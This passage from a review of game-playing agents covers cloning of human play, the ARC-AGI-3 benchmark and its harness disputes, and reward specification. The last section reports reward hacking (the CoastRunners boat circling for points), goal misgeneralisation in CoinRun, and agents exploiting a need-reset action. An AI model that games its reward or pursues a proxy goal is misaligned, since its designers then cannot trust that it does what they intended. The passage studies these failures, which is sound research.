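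Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. Malyshau trained Cortex, a much smaller network, on 475 hours of Quake alone. Cortex got past the opening rooms in all 40 attempts but never finished the first level. NitroGen never got past those rooms in its five attempts, and neither did Pixels2Play, an agent trained on over 8,300 hours of play from several games. The comparison is rough because Malyshau had to convert NitroGen's gamepad commands to keyboard and mouse and gave it no jump button. When all three agents started partway through the level, they reached similar points.

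*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports an average score of 0.064 for NitroGen across five games, on a scale from 0 to 1. GameScaling-9B, trained on only 1,600 hours of human play, averaged 0.361. Training on more hours and more games evidently doesn't guarantee better transfer.

### Game-TARS: players who think aloud

ByteDance recorded its players' screens, keys and mouse movements directly and asked them to think aloud. Software transcribed the speech, and the agent learned to produce both thoughts and actions. It started from a model already trained on images and text, and learned from over 20,000 hours of play in more than 500 games.

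In one training stage, called reinforcement fine-tuning, the model proposes a thought and then an action, and the researchers keep the thought only if the action matches the one the human player took. This stage doesn't use the games' points.

The unseen games were four browser games, the Doom-based shooter ViZDoom, and MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator. Each browser game had its own measure:

- time to the first checkpoint in a racing game
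- levels completed in 20 seconds in a jumping game
- score after 20 seconds in Temple Run, a running game
- total score before failure in a flying game

The agent received the basic rules and controls in writing, and the browser games paused while it chose its actions. It beat novices in the jumping and flying games and came close to them in the other two. These comparisons use the agent's best run and the best human result, so they are weak evidence of how reliably it plays. The researchers also compared it with general-purpose models such as GPT-5, but not with the same network trained without the game recordings.

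Adding recordings of other games to the training data raised the success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and other computer tasks raised it to 72%. However, Minecraft was also in the training data. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes this kind of result, on new tasks in a familiar game, from transfer to an unseen game.

### SIMA 2: instructions and checked tasks

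In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a version of the language model Gemini to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. Most of its game data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so each of those recordings came with a stated goal, such as making a stone axe.

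SIMA 2 then practised tasks in the training games and earned a reward when a program confirmed success. It was therefore trained partly with rewards, but none came from Minecraft or the Viking survival game ASKA, the two unseen games used to measure transfer. Programs judged success by reading on-screen text in ASKA and by checking the game's internal state in Minecraft. In some of the training games, five human raters judged each attempt.

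SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. People who had never played the games succeeded on their first attempts at 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team say SIMA 2's initial performance approaches that of these players, but they warn against reading much into the comparison because people more often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored poorly.

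Comparing SIMA 2 with Gemini is a more useful way to judge the value of the recordings than comparing it with SIMA 1, which has a different base model and lacks SIMA 2's additional training with rewards. Two Gemini models without training on game actions completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training environments, where SIMA 2 came close to human performance. But the SIMA Team don't give such a baseline for ASKA or Minecraft. General knowledge probably helped SIMA 2 in Minecraft, which people discuss widely online.

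### Rewards from another model

After these tests, the SIMA Team let the agent practise in ASKA without human recordings or points.

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task, such as picking up sticks.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so.
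4. The agent trains on its scored attempts and tries again.

The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of recordings. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

The agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. Its score eventually passed 50 on all of them, and its average exceeded that of people with several hours' experience of ASKA. But the same model scored these results and supplied the training rewards, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model scores highly. A separate test, in which researchers told the agent what to do next, provides better evidence. The version that had practised tasks chosen by Gemini built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

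The team also tried this in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. After the agent practised in city scenes, its scores improved on most tasks in natural scenes where it had not practised.

A reward of this kind can work in a game that has no points, or whose points the agent cannot see. It still requires a stated task and a model that can detect success. If the game's real objective is unknown, whoever sets the task has to guess it.

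### What the newer agents use

Several systems from 2026 use recordings only as a starting point. *Player-1* (2026) begins with 6,044 selected recordings and then learns from synthetic experience. The controller in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) first copies a larger model and then trains on scores. Its developers kept only 395 of 2,522 browser games because they needed games with an identifiable score that changed often. During score training, the controller is told only to discover the controls and make progress, so it gets less guidance about the goal than SIMA 2 but more feedback from scores.

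"Trained on human play" can therefore describe agents with quite different sources of guidance.

| Agent | Goal given in words? | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, after cloning | No | None |
| VPT, final version | No | Items leading to a diamond pickaxe |
| NitroGen | No | None |
| Game-TARS | Yes | None from the games' points |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Completed tasks in the training games |
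| SIMA 2, after practice in ASKA | Yes | Also Gemini's scores in ASKA |

Cloning recorded human play removes the need for a reward or a written goal, but the agent still learns behaviour that people chose for a purpose. People who want to win a fight attack their opponents and avoid damage, and an agent that copies them acquires the same tendencies.

### Skills or habits of human players?

These agents may have learned skills useful under any scoring system, such as aiming, steering around obstacles and timing a jump. They may also have learned what players usually want and how designers usually signal it, for example that enemies are to be attacked and that the W key moves the player forward. Both would help in a typical new game, but only the skills would help in a game that awarded points for something unusual.

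Gemini's low scores are evidence that skill matters, because it already knows a lot about what axes and campfires are for but could rarely act on that knowledge without training on game actions. *GameWAM* (2026) also provides some evidence. It trained an agent on Minecraft and ran it unchanged in VoxeLibre, a similar block-based game, where the agent chopped down trees in 85% of attempts and killed cows in 10%. However, the two games have much in common, and *GameWAM* left out tasks involving menus, which follow different conventions in each game.

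Human players aren't always necessary for transfer. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026), a network learned from teacher agents in two or three browser games and then played unseen ones. According to the survey, the teachers followed written rules, and the network completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one new game and 24 of 30 in another, compared with 19 and 12 for the best baselines. The rules still reflect what the people who wrote them wanted the teachers to achieve.

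Habit also plays a part. The ByteDance researchers found that their model might press Space to jump even when the instructions assigned jumping to the up arrow. They responded by swapping keys at random in the recordings and describing the new controls in the instructions. NitroGen's results fit either explanation, since combat and navigation involve both skills and conventions that many games share. Its small gain on game-specific tasks suggests that pre-training helps less when a game has less in common with others.

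A clearer test would keep a game's graphics and dynamics but change what earns points. An action game, for example, could reward passing enemies without hurting them. Researchers could then train a cloned agent and an untrained one on this reward. If the cloned agent learned faster, the skills it had copied would have helped. If it learned more slowly, the cause would probably be its habit of attacking. VPT's pickaxe experiment can't separate the effects of skills and habits, because it rewarded steps along a path that human players often take.

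Changing the controls without announcing it would also test whether an agent has a general skill for working out controls. An agent with that skill should recover after a few attempts, while one that relies on familiar keys would keep making the same mistakes.

Researchers could also vary the recordings. One agent would copy people playing normally, another would copy people pursuing randomly assigned goals, and a third would copy a curious agent. The recordings would cover the same games for the same number of hours. Testing all three agents under ordinary and unusual scoring rules would show how much of the benefit depends on human aims, and whether copying a curious agent can prepare an agent similarly well.

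## ARC-AGI-3, games that do not state their goal

Agents that copy human players benefit from conventions that many commercial games share. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games that avoid such conventions and leave the player to work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released the full collection in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best language models scored below 1% that month. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

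### What the games look like

The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Every game offers some of the same seven actions: five keys, undo and selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has a series of levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) briefly describes three games that the foundation released early. In ls20, the player moves around a map to bring a symbol to an object, and must transform the symbol along the way until it matches. In ft09, the player reproduces a pattern. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights. First-time players don't see these descriptions, and the games' names don't indicate what to do.

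The designers assumed only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They used no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go". They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

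ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test companies' models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public games should help less than if all the games were alike.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them.

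### The feedback that remains

After each action, the player sees the resulting frame, or several frames if something moves across the screen. A language model receives the frames as text, along with the current level number. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models get no other feedback. They receive neither their score nor an explanation of how ARC Prize calculates it.

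The games therefore do not state their goal, but the model can tell when it has succeeded because it reaches the next level. In reinforcement learning terms, reaching the next level is a very sparse extrinsic reward. The instructions also state that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, which directs it to look for whatever advances the level. An agent in the five-cell corridor would be in a similar position if it were told that one end held a prize but not which end.

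The first level is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial. In ls20, random play wins it once in 355 attempts. Winning gives the player one example of the goal being met, which it can use on the next level. If a game hid the level number too, the player could explore it thoroughly and never learn whether its theory of the goal was right.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize compares the number of actions an agent takes to complete a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The baseline is the median among first-time players who completed that level, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. The agent's score for the level is

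$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where the ratio counts for at most 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Only moves in the game count as actions. The agent can think or run calculations for as long as it likes between moves.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose an agent completes three levels and then gets stuck.

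| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent scores 2.25 out of 15, or 15%. It would score 23% if ARC Prize didn't square the ratio. Taking ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1% of the credit for a level. When testing companies' models, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since completing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

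People lose credit under this formula too. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 30% is therefore closer to ordinary human play than it sounds, although the hidden games are harder and the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Agents that search for what responds

Before the full release, ARC Prize ran a contest from 18 July to 19 August 2025. Developers could train and test their agents on the three public games, and ARC Prize then ran the agents on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* describes the aim as completing the most levels, so the ranking doesn't follow the efficiency scores below.

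| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of frames, plus a learned value function | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of frames | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random actions guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
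| Fluxonian | Language model with a small special-purpose language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random actions and a language model that watches video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The winner, StochasticGoose, came from a team at Tufa Labs led by Dries Smit. Its small image-processing network learns during play to predict which actions will change the frame, and the agent favours those actions. In a replay of vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. After that, it explored much more efficiently than random clicking would.

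This is training without a score, but it happens inside the new game instead of beforehand. Unlike a curious agent, StochasticGoose looks for actions it expects to have an effect, whether or not the result is new. Its weakness is that it values a switch that only changes a colour as much as one that opens the way to the exit.

Blind Squirrel and Explore It Till You Solve It record each distinct frame as a point on a map and each action as a link between points. The map helps an agent avoid loops and find untried actions. When Blind Squirrel completes a level, it works backwards to label each frame with its distance from the end, then trains a network to prefer actions that shorten that distance. Explore It Till You Solve It, by Evgenii Rudakov, uses the map but doesn't train a network. Rudakov and his colleagues later reported that a graph-based explorer of this kind solved a median of 30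 of 52 levels.

### What these agents carried from game to game

ARC Prize's accounts of the contest don't specify whether StochasticGoose kept any network weights between games. The replay suggests that it started afresh, because the agent still had to discover what was clickable in vc33, a game its developers had access to during the contest. A map of one game's frames is no use in another game, and distances to the end of one level are little help in a game with different rules.

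The exploration rule clearly did carry over: try things that have an effect, and don't repeat what leads nowhere. But programmers wrote this rule, whereas Parisi and colleagues' agents learned to pick up keys in earlier games. The ARC-AGI-3 agents' success is therefore weak evidence that learned exploration transfers between unrelated games.

The rule also takes many actions. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per completed level, counting those on levels it never finished. Explore It Till You Solve It completed 12 levels but scored slightly less than Tomas Engine, which completed one level in 79 actions and crashed often. Fluxonian scored higher with five levels than Blind Squirrel did with 13. With only three hidden games, luck may explain some of these differences, but careful search evidently found many solutions and took too many actions to find them.

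ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy for random search. For the full collection, it required that random play succeed in no more than one of 10,000 attempts at a level, although it tolerates occasional lucky wins on the tutorial levels. The limit on actions would also be a problem for StochasticGoose. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, people complete the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions. A limit of five times that number would stop the agent before its 25th action, long before it finished the 350 clicks.

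### From a blank network to a language model

Tufa Labs changed its approach for the 2026 competition. ARC Prize awarded its new agent, The Duck, first place at the first milestone, which closed on 30 June. The Duck uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available language model small enough to run locally. The model writes short Python programs to examine the grid and try actions, reads the results and continues. When the conversation grows too long, the agent drops the oldest messages.

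The team reported that hand-made tools hurt The Duck's performance, and that its gains came from better underlying models and from showing the model images as well as text. The second- and third-placed agents both used another open model, Gemma-4-31B, to look at the board and choose actions directly. Reki, in second place, also had a rule against clicking on types of object that had never responded during the current level. That rule is a hand-written version of what StochasticGoose learned.

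The developer of the third-placed agent found that results on the public games poorly predicted its ranking on the hidden ones, as one would expect if the hidden games require different skills. The second milestone closed on 30 September, and ARC Prize plans to announce the final results on 4 December 2026.

### Six months of language model scores

The large companies' models improved much faster than one would have expected from the contest's history. These are their scores on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test such models, all run with ARC Prize's own software.

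| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March release, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was about 20 times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 nearly quadrupled that record in July.

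In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Thinking longer before each move could make a run cheaper. With ARC Prize's software, the maximum thinking setting scored 62.7% and cost \$26,098. The medium setting scored 38.6% but cost \$48,090 because the model needed more moves.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

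ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs from when models still scored below 1%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare these strategies with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the ordinary test, so they ran it again in a mode that asked for fuller explanations.

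The models often interpreted an unfamiliar game as a version of one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong or Breakout. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout and used its actions to test the wrong idea. A slight visual resemblance was enough to suggest a whole set of rules. Atari agents learn similar shortcuts, but they learn them from practice on a particular game, while these models were misled by their general knowledge of games.

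The most common error was to notice what an action did without seeing why it mattered. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 knew how to turn the container by its fourth action and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. It didn't find the goal, even though its knowledge of the dynamics was partly correct.

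Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model inferred from its earlier success that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

In ar25, by contrast, Opus identified the mirrored movement by its fourth action and won the first level for the right reason. On the second level, it found after 227 actions that the mirror line could move, but then inferred rules that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect but never used it, because it kept switching between guesses about what kind of game it was playing.

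In these cases, knowledge from training interfered with a new task. This doesn't strictly establish negative transfer, which would require a comparison with a model that lacked the knowledge. A network learning from scratch would be unlikely to have done better within the same number of actions.

### A harness made for other games

The software around a model, called its *harness*, determines how the model receives each frame, what it can remember and whether it has tools such as a code editor. The choice of harness makes a large difference in ARC-AGI-3 because the games are long and each frame takes up a lot of text.

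A Duke University team built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its history of frames and actions. With this harness, the model solved the three early public games in about as many actions as people took. Symbolica AI solved the same games with a different design, in which a coordinating model sends tasks to other models and receives short summaries.

ARC Prize then tested the Duke harness on public games that its developers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without the harness.

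The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents this as evidence that a harness built for familiar games doesn't help in unfamiliar ones. But according to the paper, both TR87 and BP35 were new to the Duke team, which had worked on three other games. The harness therefore transferred very well to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another, and two games are too few to show which result is typical.

ARC Prize excludes harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 from its official results because they may contain much human insight into the games. To show that a high public score can mean little, it also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying people's moves.

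### The dispute over memory

OpenAI objected to a different part of the harness. When its researchers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, they found that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 frames.

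OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. The company uses both settings in its own products. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% on the public games, so the fair comparison is with the 13.3% Sol scored on those games with ARC Prize's harness, rather than with the official 7.8% that people have used. Because Opus 5's 30.2% came from the hidden games, it also isn't clear that Sol with OpenAI's settings would have beaten it.

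| Model and games | ARC Prize's harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden games | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. The *Standard* harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The Decoder reported that Chollet had responded to OpenAI's findings by acknowledging "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but that he considered the differences acceptable if companies stated their settings and costs clearly.

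The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them have the same simple memory. The Provider Adapter score is better for measuring how well a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the model keeps some of its thoughts from one move to the next, as a human tester does. Unlike a harness made for particular games, neither memory setting gives the model hints about what to do.

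Astra's 99.9% is therefore a legitimate result, but comparing it with Sol's 7.8% is misleading. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this comparison spread widely even though the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement within a few months.

### Where the ability could have come from

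Before they play, language models learn to predict text in pre-training, which doesn't involve any game's score. Developers then train them further, partly by rewarding correct solutions to problems that a program can check. During a test, the models' weights stay fixed, so they can keep what they learn about the game only in the conversation. Pappalardo's ULEE agents adapted to new tasks in a similar way.

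The harness results show that much of the success depends on what happens during play. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, and preserving its reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize found that Astra describes an unfamiliar game as a set of logical rules in its own compact notation. In s5i5, for example, it recorded the direction of a central hub, the lengths of the attached parts, and which control performed each operation. This is a world model, but Astra wrote it down during the game instead of storing it in a network beforehand.

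Long deliberation doesn't seem to be essential, however. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Astra may still have done some reasoning at that setting, since it could use the record of the game and any notes in its replies. But the score suggests that training had already made Astra good at exploring such games and recognising their rules, so it didn't need to think at length about every move.

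Pre-training on text probably gives the models some of what they need, including the idea that a game has levels and that objects may serve a purpose, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that models without additional reasoning still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's much older set of puzzles, which involve no exploration. The models that mistook new games for Breakout had plenty of knowledge from pre-training but applied it badly.

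Reinforcement learning on other tasks could have taught later models to test a theory and abandon it when it fails. The training could also have included games much like these. A developer can't train on the hidden games, but it can generate many similar ones and reward the model for winning. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard code for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

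ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's success on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the benchmark's format became public. Training on similar puzzles is therefore plausible, though there is no direct evidence of it.

Witness, a separate set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning keeps private, offers some indirect evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre, but his tests can't identify what data Anthropic used.

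Even less evidence is available for Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes its use of symbolic world models but regrets that little is known about how the system works, and he considers the robustness of this ability the key open question. To separate the explanations, developers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and compare a version trained only on tasks such as mathematics and programming with one also trained on games. If the version without games did nearly as well, that would be strong evidence of transfer from very different tasks to games with unstated goals.

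## Whether training without a score avoids the reward-specification problem

In most of the experiments so far, an agent was judged to transfer well if it earned more points in the target game. But designers usually care about points only because they expect them to measure something else, such as winning. If the points measure it badly, an agent can adapt perfectly to the new score and still do the wrong thing. Training without a score seems to avoid this problem, because the designer can state the goal after the agent has learned the game.

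### A boat race and a coin

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points only by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the company's researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

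Under that score, a boat can earn more by circling than by racing. Suppose it can hit 30 equally valued targets in a full race and three in each circle. After eleven circles it has hit 33, and it can keep going. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. If the bonus were potential-based, the boat would lose whatever it had gained by the time it returned to its starting point (ignoring discounting), so circling would earn nothing.

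In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, agents trained with a correct reward still learned the wrong thing. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end but generally ignored the coin.

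To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, so its policy was to go right rather than to reach the wall. Its value function, however, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Training on a correct reward had therefore given the agent's policy and value function different goals, both of them wrong.

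Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by the reward the agent earns. In *reward misspecification*, the agent behaves in an unintended way and scores highly. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it acts capably in a new environment but scores poorly because it pursues something other than the reward. By this distinction, the Kangaroo agents that stayed to punch monkeys are closer to the CoastRunners case, since punching earned them more points than climbing to the joey. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together, when a designer states the goal imperfectly and the agent also generalises badly.

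### Which change exposes which failure

Changing the scoring system would show the failure in CoastRunners. The agent scores 20% more than people, but it would get no points if the game rewarded only finishing the race.

In CoinRun, changing the points on the training levels would reveal very little about whether the agent had learned to seek coins or to run right. If the designer moved the 10 points from the coin to the wall beside it, the agent would earn about as much as before. If touching the coin subtracted 10 points instead, the agent would lose them in either case. To tell the two apart, the designer has to move the coin and keep the scoring the same.

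| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Finish the race | Reach the coin |
| Reward in training | Points for targets | 10 points for the coin |
| Learned behaviour | Circle in a lagoon | Run to the right |
| Change that exposes the failure | Points for finishing | Coin in a different place |

### The argument for stating the goal later

These two cases suggest an argument for leaving out the score. The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something that happened to accompany the reward, and an agent that has never received a reward cannot have done this. The designer can also specify the goal after seeing what the game contains. A designer who had watched a curiosity-driven agent steer its boat in circles in the lagoon would probably have hesitated to use the points for targets as the reward.

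Mistakes in the reward could also be faster to correct. An agent trained with a score may need long retraining after each change to the reward. A behavioural foundation model, which holds policies for many rewards in one environment, can switch policies after a short calculation, so the designer could try a reward, watch the result and revise it. Experiments with these models support the claim that switching is fast, but revision only helps with errors that show up while the designer is watching.

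### Habits can form without points

An agent cannot overfit to a score it has never received, but it can learn a habit that happens to earn the reward later. Suppose an agent explores the CoinRun training levels for novelty. New scenery lies to the right, so the agent will probably learn to run right. When the designer adds 10 points for the coin, the agent already earns them by running right, and nothing in the training levels corrects the habit. The agent could end up with the same wrong goal as the score-trained agent.

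This prediction is untested, but it follows from Langosco and colleagues' explanation of the failure. Their training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end, so the agent learned whichever was easier. Training without a score removes information and does not help distinguish the two.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably. Varying the reward's position helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

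*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how to choose training levels so that rare exceptions affect what an agent learns. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earned. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, but up to 10 points on that level. A method that searches for levels with high regret will therefore keep selecting the exception. In generated grid worlds, agents trained with such methods were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than agents trained on randomly chosen levels, though the methods did not always find the policy recommended in theory. The methods need a reward to calculate regret, so they can guide training without a score only if invented goals replace the real one.

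No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test goal misgeneralisation, or the effects of a misspecified reward, in agents pre-trained entirely without reward. The closest test of whether early habits survive used rewards in both stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a different combination of colour and shape. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, for a total of 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. To measure preferences, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

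Agents remained attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training changes the values of the current goal's features, and can also change the values of features that the network does not fully distinguish from them.

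Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, that the network never confuses them, and that training continues until the goal is worth 4. An agent trained on a red diamond learns 2 for red and 2 for diamond. If the next goal is a red cross, it starts at 2 because it is red. Training splits the missing 2 equally between red and cross, making red worth 3 and cross worth 1. The red cross is now worth 4, but a red diamond is worth 5, so in this idealised case the agent would still prefer its old goal. This preference would not have shown during the second stage of training, because the maze contained no diamonds.

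A habit formed through curiosity might persist in the same way, but Brown and Young did not test this. Researchers could test it directly on the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. They would train some agents for coverage and then for the coin, and others for the coin throughout, with the same total number of steps. They would then move the coin and count how often each group went after it.

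### The designer's choices return in another form

A designer who leaves out the score still has to decide what the agent finds rewarding, what it can represent and where it practises. Pappalardo argues that the central question in unsupervised training becomes how to generate and select the agent's practice goals. In the earlier experiments, the end-of-game signal leaked information about the score, and a colour-changing ball in the practice rooms altered how agents explored. The way practice goals were described also determined whether Pappalardo's agents could adapt to unlocking doors.

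Intrinsic rewards can also have loopholes. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a reward that should have been hard to exploit because it has an upper limit. The agent has three artificial needs that grow over time and fall when it sees a new view, picks up an object, or opens or closes a door. At each step, it earns the decrease in the sum of the squares of these needs. All three needs start at 0.5, so the sum starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, and the agent cannot earn more than that in one game.

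Metoyer added a reward based on artificial needs to the reward for a MiniGrid task that requires the agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one set of 20 runs, 11 agents learned the task with the task reward alone, and all 20 learned it with both rewards. When Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that set all their needs to zero, only 1 of 20 learned the task. Across four training setups, the extra action reduced the number of successful agents from 71 out of 80 to 2.

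Because of the upper limit, neglecting the task was never the best policy on the layouts Metoyer checked. An agent could earn at most 0.75 without finishing, while a good route with one or two resets earned at least 1.46. The learning algorithm still failed to find the better policy. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random rather than fixed on the reset button, and in some setups they pressed it less often than chance. Subtracting 0.1 points per press was enough for all 20 agents to learn the task again.

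These agents received the task reward throughout, so the experiment shows what can go wrong with an intrinsic reward, but not what happens after training without a score. It also shows how a reward that appears general can contain the designer's knowledge of the task. When Metoyer removed the needs for handling objects and doors and kept only the need for new views, 11 of 20 agents learned the task at one rate of need growth, and none did at a faster rate. With an ordinary novelty bonus, 17 learned it. The advantage had come mainly from building into the reward the knowledge that keys and doors matter.

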